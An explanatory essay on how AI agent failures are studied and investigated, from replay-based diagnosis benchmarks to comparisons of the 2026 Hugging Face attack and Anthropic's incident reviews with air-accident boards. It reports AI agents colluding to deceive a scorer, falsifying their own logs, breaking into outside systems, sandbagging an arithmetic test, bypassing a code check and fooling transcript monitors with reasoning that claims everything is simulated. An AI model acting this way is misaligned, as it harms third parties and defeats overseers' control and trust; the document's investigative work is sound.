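Small failures of replay would matter less if agents nearly always did the same thing in the same situation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but they could not do so for reasoning models, so some of those models' variation probably comes from ordinary sampling.

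For each task, the researchers took the proportion of successful runs, p, and calculated

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because the score doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The scale is harsh, but with only five runs, an agent that succeeded or failed by the toss of a coin would still average 0.2.

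Consistency was low for all the models. They tended to use similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Rabanser and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where the FAA requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically.

Running a set of safety tests once therefore gives weak evidence about an agent, even about how it performs on those tests. A developer can cheaply repeat the tests and report how much the results vary, so even an inconsistent agent's failure rate can be measured well. But the extra runs improve the estimate only for the tasks in the tests.

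### Whether outsiders can repeat published safety tests

The strongest check on a safety claim is for someone else to repeat the test. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) that repeating the test is hardest for the claims that matter most, a pattern they call "evidential inversion". Researchers who report a score on a standard image-recognition test usually release the code, the model and the test questions, but a developer that reports how often its model refuses harmful requests may publish only the percentage. When outside testers conclude that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons, the public often gets only a few paragraphs that don't include the test protocol.

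Vishwarupe and colleagues based this ranking on their own judgement and published transparency ratings, without trying to rerun the tests. Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute was among the outside bodies that evaluated the model. But key parts of the risk assessment were redacted, many tests relied on internal methods, and outsiders could not repeat the tests behind the safety claims. The researchers chose this case because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure available.

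Outsiders usually lack the prompts, the grading rules, the exact model version or the reasons for choosing a particular danger threshold, and deterministic software would not supply these. With that information and access to the model, they could run the test many times and see whether their failure rate matched the developer's. This requires only distributional replay, which means reproducing the distribution of results and not each exact output. Developers can also keep the test environment the same between runs. For one evaluation, Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that later runs would search the same material.

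Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon could itself help someone build one. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors would normally publish everything needed to rerun a test. If publication would be dangerous, they would show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors. If that were also impossible, they could still make the claim in the paper, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

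## Rerunning a failure with one change to find its cause

A developer who can restore a failed run to an earlier point can also change something there and see whether the run still fails. Researchers call this counterfactual replay.

The "cause" of a failure can mean the step where the run went wrong, the model's reason for taking that step, or whatever in its training made it tend to act that way. Changing a single action and rerunning the agent is a good way to find the step. Investigators usually look for the reason by changing the model's instructions or surroundings, and they have to retrain the model to find the source in training.

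### Changing one action

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to test how well one model can diagnose another's failure. Their procedure goes like this:

1. The diagnosing model reads the failed run, picks one step, t, and proposes one action to replace the agent's own.
2. The software restores the environment to its state just before step t. It does this by repeating every earlier action, and it checks that each result matches the record byte for byte.
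3. The software carries out the replacement action and shows the agent the result.
4. The same agent continues alone until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps, and an automatic check decides whether it succeeded. The software repeats this k times, because the agent's choices vary.
5. The software restores the same state again, carries out the agent's original action, and lets the agent continue another k times. These runs are the placebo.

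The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is

causal repair = (successes after the change)/k − (successes after the placebo)/k

An agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help, and the placebo measures how often that happens.

In one of the failed runs, an agent had to compensate a retailer's customer for late deliveries. It issued refunds, emailed the customer and closed the case after 44 steps, but the check found the email missing or incomplete. One diagnosing model rewrote the email, which the agent had sent at step 43. The agent then succeeded in 4 of 5 continuations, compared with 1 of 5 after its original email:

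4/5 − 1/5 = 0.6, or +60 points

Without the placebo, an investigator would have credited the new email with 80 points.

The placebo has to start from the same step as the change. Another model changed a refund at step 42 instead. None of the five continuations with the changed refund succeeded, but three of five with the original refund did, so this diagnosis scored −60. The placebo probably did better from step 42 because the agent had not yet sent the faulty email and could write a new one.

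Five continuations are very few for judging a single failure. If the new email had made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would still appear by chance about 10% of the time. With 50 continuations of each kind and the same success rates, the estimate of the email's effect would be accurate to within about 16 percentage points. An investigator explaining one important failure can get that precision by paying for more computing.

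### How well models diagnose failures

Canale and Soulis ran their test in OpsWorld, which they built to simulate an online retailer's back office. Agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records, and the tasks contain traps such as an outdated policy or two customers with the same name. The researchers kept only systematic failures, meaning the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task and succeeded at most one time in five when restarted. That left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each.

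Thirteen models diagnosed all 62 failures. xAI's Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest was +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. It is also unfair to Anthropic's models, which ran below their highest reasoning setting. One of them gained 15 points when the researchers raised the setting.

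As a placebo, the researchers replayed the agent's own action at a random step, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the placebo, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have scored almost 28 points.

There were five failures that no model repaired. Canale and Soulis suggest that some runs contain several independent mistakes, which a single action can't correct. Other failures can be repaired in more than one place. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, an investigator could make it read the policy or correct the payment, and the benchmark accepts either. A high score therefore means that the change would have prevented the failure, but the change may not be where the trouble began.

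The researchers also asked five models to supervise runs live. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it, but it could intervene only once per run and did not know whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored +45.2 as a diagnoser but +30.6 as a supervisor on the same failures, the weakest supervision result of the five. It tended to intervene early and make the agent look something up, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. A small open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was one of the two best supervisors. Only one of the four models tested in both roles showed a clear gap, so this may not be a general pattern. Still, for a developer choosing a model to monitor its agents, the best model at explaining failures may not be the best at preventing them.

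OpsWorld makes replay unusually easy. Its whole state is a set of records in memory, and each tool always gives the same result for the same input. It has no live websites, other agents or customers who react to a strange email, all of which make real runs harder to restore.

The failures are also of a limited kind. The 62 failures were mistakes by agents that were not trying to hide anything, and one small model produced 41 of them. When the researchers looked for failures by a stronger agent, 210 attempts yielded only three systematic ones, and none qualified because the agent usually recovered when restarted. ReplayRCA is therefore weak evidence about the occasional failures of capable agents, which a safety case would most need to explain.

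### Diagnosis from the transcript alone

Most earlier tests of diagnosis did not rerun the failure. A model read the transcript and named the faulty step, and researchers compared its answer with a label, usually one assigned by a human.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *LongRCA Bench*. They collected 1,140 failed runs from coding, web-browsing, travel-planning and other tasks, with an average of 156 steps per run. In each run, students marked the earliest decisive error that was never corrected. The median run continued for 48 more steps after that error. In one run, an agent planning a trip treated a nightly room price as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected a different part of the budget but not the room price.

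The best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of the runs. The researchers' own method reached 24.1% with the same model. It picks out suspicious steps, then checks whether the error was already in the earlier instructions. Even when the researchers counted any answer within five steps as correct, it succeeded only 37.4% of the time.

People also find this difficult. When two annotators marked the same run, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of pairs, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts reviewed the disagreements to produce the final labels. But a model that disagrees with a label may still have found a step where a change would have made the run succeed.

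Labels can also make bad methods look good. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always picks the last step as the decisive one matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. On failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, the rule did barely better than chance.

Agents often fail by giving up. In the researchers' own collection of customer-service runs, most of the failed agents stopped while the task was still achievable. No single step had made failure inevitable, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent gave up, at or near the end. Only 66 of 596 failures contained an action that made the right result impossible to reach. For the rest, it makes more sense to ask what would have got the agent going again, as Canale and Soulis do. Under their scoring, GPT-6.1 Sol's causal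 repair fell from +45.2 to +28.1 when they forced it to change the final step.

### Why the model took the step

Suppose a company catches an agent deleting the code that monitors it. The agent may have been trying to make the program run faster, in which case a filter that requires approval before destructive commands might be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it would probably look for a way around the filter. Replay can confirm that the deletion mattered without showing which explanation is right.

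*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* (2026) uses the term "model forensics" for investigating whether a model's harmful action was misalignment or a mistake. The action counts as misalignment if the model knew it went against the user's intentions, and as a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm. The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, but stopped doing so once the prompt made clear that the instruction to allow shutdown had priority over finishing their maths problems.

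In one experiment, the researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, to add an automatic check to a software library and then save its work. The library already contained many errors, so the check blocked the save. The model was supposed to fix them all, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check. Its reasoning text often included remarks about how much work the fixes would be.

The researchers tested possible explanations by working out what each one predicted:

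- If the model was avoiding effort, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix. The rate fell steadily as they removed errors.
- If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes say that the errors should stay when asked about the situation in the third person. It never did.
- If it knew that the developer would disapprove, it might try to hide the shortcut. They let it choose between a broad review of its work and a narrow one that would miss the cheating. It did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating.

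They concluded that the model really was avoiding effort, but they found no substantial evidence of misalignment. The second finding is weaker because the model may have recognised the test, found the choice confusing, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up.

Nobody has an independent record of a model's motives to check such conclusions against, so *Model Incrimination*, the research paper on this work, relies on agreement between different experiments. Investigators usually get their first hypotheses from the model's chain of thought, so the method would be harder to use on models that reason without readable text. The method also works only if the developer saved enough records of the incident to reproduce it closely.

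Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. In *Why did my model do that?* (2026), the researchers asked another model, Kimi K2.5, to improve a funding pitch for a company based in Myanmar. The company's files showed that its main client used its product for mass surveillance, and the model warned investors about this in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling details cut the rate to 35%, more than any other single change did, although the model cited legal compliance and investor protection more often than ethical concerns when it explained its edits. Moving the company to Sweden made little difference on its own, but it cut the rate from 19% to 3% after the researchers had removed several of the model's other reasons to warn investors.

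#### The dispute over o3

The main disagreement about these methods is over what an investigator can conclude when a change to the prompt makes bad behaviour disappear. It arose over OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Earlier research had found that o3 deliberately did badly in an arithmetic test after reading that the developer would not deploy models that scored above 50%, and would train them to forget arithmetic. The forensics researchers edited the prompt to try to clarify what the developer wanted. For example, they deleted a sentence about seeing whether the model could be deployed, and marked the passage about the consequences as being for developers only. The model then stopped underperforming, which suggested that it had simply misunderstood what the developer wanted.

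A member of the earlier research team commented on *Why did my model do that?* that such experiments are useful but that the conclusion was inaccurate for o3. The commenter argued that some combination of changes will almost always remove a bad behaviour, even in a model trained to underperform on purpose. Reasoning models also tend to produce elaborate arguments that the user must have wanted the bad result, so a model's apparent confusion is weak evidence that it didn't misbehave on purpose.

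The forensics researchers answered that they had designed the changes for a different model, DeepSeek R1, and applied them to o3 without adjustment, rather than searching for changes that happened to work. They had also avoided telling o3 outright to do its best. But they wanted to see whether o3 would still underperform selectively if the prompt never mentioned deployment.

The critic had results from such a test. With a minimal prompt, o3's accuracy was still 10.6 percentage points lower when the document warned of the original consequences. When the consequence was trivial, such as losing points or an update to a spreadsheet, accuracy did not drop significantly. The forensics researchers agreed that this met their objection and offered to withdraw the sentence implying that confusion was a sufficient explanation. The critic claimed only that some of the underperformance came from a preference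 for being deployed.

The critic's test was more informative than deleting the sentence about deployment, because the two explanations predicted different results when the consequences were trivial. A model that mistook the document for an instruction to do badly should still have made that mistake. Deleting the sentence couldn't separate the explanations, since the sentence might have either caused the confusion or drawn attention to the motive.

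A change can also be informative when the behaviour persists. Anthropic investigated a real incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. It edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. This counts against the explanation that it attacked only because it thought its actions would do no real harm.

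### What in training produced the tendency

These reruns don't change the weights, so they can't show how the model acquired a tendency. An investigator can search the training data for examples that resemble the behaviour, but those examples may not have caused it. To test whether they did, the investigator has to remove or alter them, retrain the model, and check whether the behaviour is less common than in a control model trained on the original data.

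Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on OLMo 2 7B, a small open model whose developers had published saved versions from different stages of training. Before one late stage, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it often complied with them if they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. During that stage, the model had trained on 378,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

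Goodfire compared the network's internal values for the model's old refusals and its new, harmful answers. It then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers matched that change. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the answer marked as better complied with a harmful request and the other refused. Goodfire went back to the version saved just before the stage at fault and retrained it with different data:

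| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap which answer is marked as better | 78% |
| Remove all data generated by the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

This is good evidence that the data caused much of the behaviour. Removing the top-ranked pairs did not worsen the model's performance in tests of maths, instruction-following and excessive refusal. But over a third of the harmful answers remained, so those pairs were not the whole cause.

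Once Goodfire had built its measure, ranking the data cost about $30 in computing, compared with about $320 for a method based on the gradients used in training and $500 for asking another language model to judge each pair. These figures exclude the retraining, which Goodfire had to repeat for each method and each amount of data removed.

Retraining is the main obstacle for larger models. Goodfire knew which stage had introduced the behaviour and had a saved version from just before it, so it only had to repeat that stage on a small model. If a tendency had built up over most of a large model's training, testing one hypothesis could cost nearly as much as the original training, and the control would cost as much again. Outsiders could do the experiment on OLMo because its developers had released the training data as well as the weights, but for most leading models only the developer can do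 it.

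## AI incident investigations compared with air-accident investigations

An air-accident investigator usually starts with a broken machine, while an AI investigator may have an undamaged copy of the system and a written record of its reasoning, and can rerun the failure with one thing changed. This better evidence should make the AI investigator's job easier, but air-accident boards have legal powers, custody of the evidence and a settled procedure, and the main AI investigations of 2026 lacked most of these.

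### How an air-accident board works

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, requires the country where an accident occurs to open an investigation. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can each send a representative. The investigation's sole purpose under the annex is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible, though difficult cases often take longer.

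In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could freely criticise the department, including the FAA. An airline must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. Until investigators take custody, nobody may disturb the wreckage except for reasons such as rescuing people or protecting it from further damage. The board can also compel witnesses to testify and companies to hand over documents.

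Much of the evidence comes from flight recorders. One stores at least 25 hours of measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions, and another records cockpit sound. These records can be lost. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off before new sound overwrote the recording of the accident. After an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, search teams needed almost two years to recover the recorders from a depth of about 3,900 metres.

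The NTSB is small and relies on engineers from the airline and the manufacturer to help it gather facts. It excludes their lawyers and insurers, and its own staff write the analysis. A 1999 study by RAND, a research institute, still warned of conflicts of interest, because the same companies may face lawsuits over the accident. The board doesn't need the companies' permission to examine the evidence or publish its findings, but it can't impose its recommendations. The FAA must respond to them but can decline to act.

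### Re-creating a failure in hardware

Air-accident investigators rerun failures too. The best-known case is the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. After one broke up near Elba in January 1954, the airline grounded its Comets while engineers made dozens of modifications to address every cause they could think of. Flights resumed in March, but a second Comet broke up in April.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British government laboratory, then put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water. Engineers pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights, while hydraulic jacks flexed the wings. They used water because it hardly compresses. A cabin full of compressed air would have exploded and scattered the evidence.

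The Comet tested in the tank had already made 1,221 pressurised flights. In June 1954, after another 1,836 simulated flights, its cabin split from a fatigue crack at the corner of an opening. Meanwhile, the Royal Navy had been recovering the aircraft lost near Elba from the seabed, and a piece of its roof showed fatigue at the corner of another opening. The test was persuasive largely because it agreed with the wreckage. The flight counts agreed less closely, as the two lost aircraft had failed after about 1,290 and 900 flights, while the tested one lasted more than 3,000. Fatigue life varies a lot between similar parts, but the laboratory could not test a hundred Comets to measure how much. Winston Churchill, then prime minister, had said that neither money nor manpower should limit the search for the cause. The public inquiry reported in February 1955, 13 months after the first crash.

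The investigation of the Space Shuttle Columbia accident also depended on a physical test. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing about 82 seconds after launch, but many people at NASA doubted that such light material could do serious damage. The investigation board had a laboratory in Texas fire foam at wing parts with a gas gun. In July, a 1.67-pound block hit a panel from another Shuttle at about 530 miles per hour and made a hole roughly 16 inches across.

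Each shot used up scarce flight hardware, so the board could fire only a few. The hole showed that foam could have caused the accident, but not how often such a strike would. The search for debris cost the US government more than $300 million and recovered 38% of the Shuttle by weight. The board published its report in August, less than seven months after the accident, and blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam.

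### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its servers during a test of their hacking ability. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an AI safety group, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

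In the test, ExploitGym, each agent received software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the test's designers, about 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another.

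About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the data, although OpenAI had never implemented this check, and they organised joint projects to deceive the scorer. Around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help other agents.

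### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, about two weeks after the attack ended, and published their report on 26 August. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the messages and the agents' raw chains of thought. This is a much richer record than a flight recorder's, since a cockpit recording contains only what the pilots said aloud.

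The investigators originally planned to spend two days on site. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set of 1,196, selected by whether the agent had used the main message board. This changed their account of events. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the work.

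To check how complete the larger set was, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the set captured a little over 90% of the activity. The sample was small enough that, by the rule of three, up to 3% of the traffic could have come from agents missing from the set even if all 100 messages had been traceable.

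Some of the agents had also altered the records of their own actions. The investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case they found was a small, obvious experiment, but they could not rule out subtler changes. Air-accident investigators often work with damaged recorders, but rarely with data that the aircraft itself may have falsified.

#### Reading the evidence with AI

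Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the analysis. This used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The search for Columbia's debris cost far more. The investigators believe they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the attackers had also run on. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the first analysis did not make clear that this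 was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second opinion, another analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had approval from the other agents.

The investigators saw no evidence that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. An error shared by the attacking and analysing copies of the model would be a common-cause failure. A different developer's model would probably have been better for at least some of the work, although it could have the same tendency to take an agent's account at face value. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the analysis alone ran to more than a thousand pages.

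#### The missing model

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that even its own researchers had no access. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just taken part in a cyberattack, but it prevented outside investigators from questioning or rerunning most of the agents. The ability to do so is the main advantage of AI investigations over physical ones.

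A model that has been locked away still exists, unlike a wing destroyed by fire, so OpenAI could later allow experiments on it in a secure setting. However, re-creating the whole incident would require restoring hundreds of agents that were responding to one another.

#### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents had used in training since May, or the agents' break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. An air-accident board would normally consider all of these.

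As usual, METR took no payment. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators stated that no redaction was important to their conclusions, apart from what they noted in the report.

The investigators were unusually frank about METR's need to stay on good terms with AI companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledged that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report, though they stood by their findings. The NTSB has much less reason to worry about this, because airlines can't refuse an investigation.

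### Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic discovered the fourth incident, from January, while preparing material for METR in August. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them, finding the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. Because the transcripts had been stored, Anthropic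 could investigate an incident that nobody had noticed for seven months, but it learned of the gap in its first search only through an outside request.

#### What the reruns revealed

When Anthropic disclosed the incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It based this judgement partly on Claude's repeated statements that the internet it had reached was simulated. In September, after rerunning parts of the incidents, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what the model claimed to believe.

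The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, whose malicious software package ended up on 15 outside machines. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

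When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model said its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it carried on with actions outside the exercise in about 45%, as before. It abandoned the original upload in every rerun only when a message said outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

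Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. Changes to the transcript affected it differently:

| What the model saw | Reruns in which it accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| Original transcript | 69% |
| Added evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| Added notice that access was forbidden | 23% |
| Explicit prohibition from the operator | 0% |

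Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real but also treated its attack as permitted. The attack looked much like Mythos 5's from the outside, but the reruns suggest that clearly stating which systems were off limits would have done more to prevent Opus 4.7's attack than evidence that the systems were real.

The third incident shows how misleading a single transcript can be. An internal research model had attacked a company's system, then recognised the company as real and stopped. That looks like a safeguard working. But when Anthropic restarted the model from this point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If each stretch of ten actions offered a fresh and independent 5.5% chance, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be

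1 − (1 − 0.055)^10 ≈ 0.43

The chances may not be independent, however. A model that has just generated a justification for continuing may be more likely to do so again, in which case it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Still, no aircraft investigator could have learned that a crew would usually not have made the lucky decision it did.

#### How well the simulations matched

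These reruns began partway through an incident, so the model had already seen a long record of its own misconduct, which might have led it to continue. So Anthropic also built simulations that started from the beginning. In one, the model faced an impossible hacking exercise on an imitation internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of the 150 runs. Of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

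The simulation reproduced the behaviour but not the whole situation. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of its surroundings as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it believed the whole environment was simulated, and in the rest it believed the systems were real but the people were bots or actors. What it treated as fake was indeed fake in the simulation, but had been real in the original incident. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test. The ranking of Mythos 5 as worst is more credible than the figure of 82%.

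Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with notes from other agents already in place. None of its eight production models carried it out. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack (exploit flaws in its scoring) carried it out in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that reward hacking in training makes such attacks more likely. But the result comes from a Claude model in a simplified setting, and the attack by OpenAI's agents may have had other causes.

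The incidents also exposed a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring. One of its systems for reviewing transcripts after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown a similar weakness when it analysed the Hugging Face transcripts. Investigators who use AI to read transcripts should therefore have some copies judge the actions without seeing the reasoning. This would not always work. The monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model described the harm in its reasoning.

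#### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no single one. Mild forms appeared in roughly 2–4% of training episodes for several models, but they did not become more common as training went on, as they should have if training consistently rewarded them. The amount of mild bias in training also did not reliably predict how the finished model behaved in tests. Models were hard to compare because each had trained on a different mix of tasks.

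Some aspects of Mythos 5's training plausibly contributed. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model had justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or program was simulated, which was usually true. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks with no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 had also trained without some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. Anthropic had trained one version with early forms of these exercises and another without. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable and tests showed only a slight decline in alignment.

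Anthropic now considers this a mistake. It went back to a saved version from midway through training and continued training it with a wider range of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the saved version. This is good evidence that the exercises help, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 was worse than some earlier models that presumably also lacked them.

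An investigation can succeed without finding a single root cause. The Columbia board also found several causes, including decisions by managers. Anthropic's choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 is the kind of decision that such a board would examine, but Anthropic was judging its own decision, using records that only it could see.

### A second opinion

Another incident gives some idea of what outside investigators can add. In nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October alongside an independent report by AISI. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the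 models they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised they were being tested.

The disagreement matters for a safety case because the better results should carry over to real use if training improved the models, but may not if the models recognised the test. A reader of only one report might not have known that the question was open.

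METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four earlier incidents, on broader terms than those for the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic promised access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. The first agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its November report on the pace of Anthropic's research is a separate project, as The Indian Express pointed out.

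METR's independence also varies between agreements. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it did not use the veto or redact anything. An aircraft manufacturer has no such right over an accident report.

The main differences between the two kinds of investigation are as follows:

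| | Air-accident board | Hugging Face investigation | Anthropic's own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the evidence | Wreckage and recorders, often damaged or hard to recover | Detailed transcripts and messages, with some gaps and alterations | Transcripts of the incidents, and 481 million others to search |
| Ability to rerun | A few expensive tests on real parts | None for the model behind about 95% of the attackers | Many reruns and simulations, though not on the real internet |
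| Custody | The board | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Independence | Separate from the industry, but uses company engineers | Unpaid outsiders, with scope and redactions controlled by OpenAI | None |
| Search for causes in design or training | Covers design, manufacture, maintenance and management | Outside the agreed scope | Training records and a retrained version examined, with no single root cause found |
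| Powers | Can compel evidence and testimony, but not changes | None | Full control of its own systems and staff |

The company best able to rerun the failure was therefore investigating itself, and the independent team could not run the main model.

### Proposals and legal duties

METR had published a proposal for independent investigations on 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. Most of the questions in the agreement had close equivalents in the proposal, such as what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. But Wijk and colleagues list three topics from the proposal that the Hugging Face investigation left out:

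- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it.

These are the questions for which an investigator would most need to rerun the model or see its training records. They are also the most useful for predicting the next failure.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, divides the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors include training data and the agent's design, contextual factors include malicious text on a website, and cognitive factors include misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The paper recommends that developers keep this material and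 give it to investigators on request. Judging by the Hugging Face case, developers should also keep precise timestamps for every action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available, so the investigators had to estimate them.

No law yet requires AI incidents to be investigated the way Annex 13 requires for air accidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires an independent investigation, and both focus on physical harm and catastrophic risk, so they may not cover a break-in that exposes only data.

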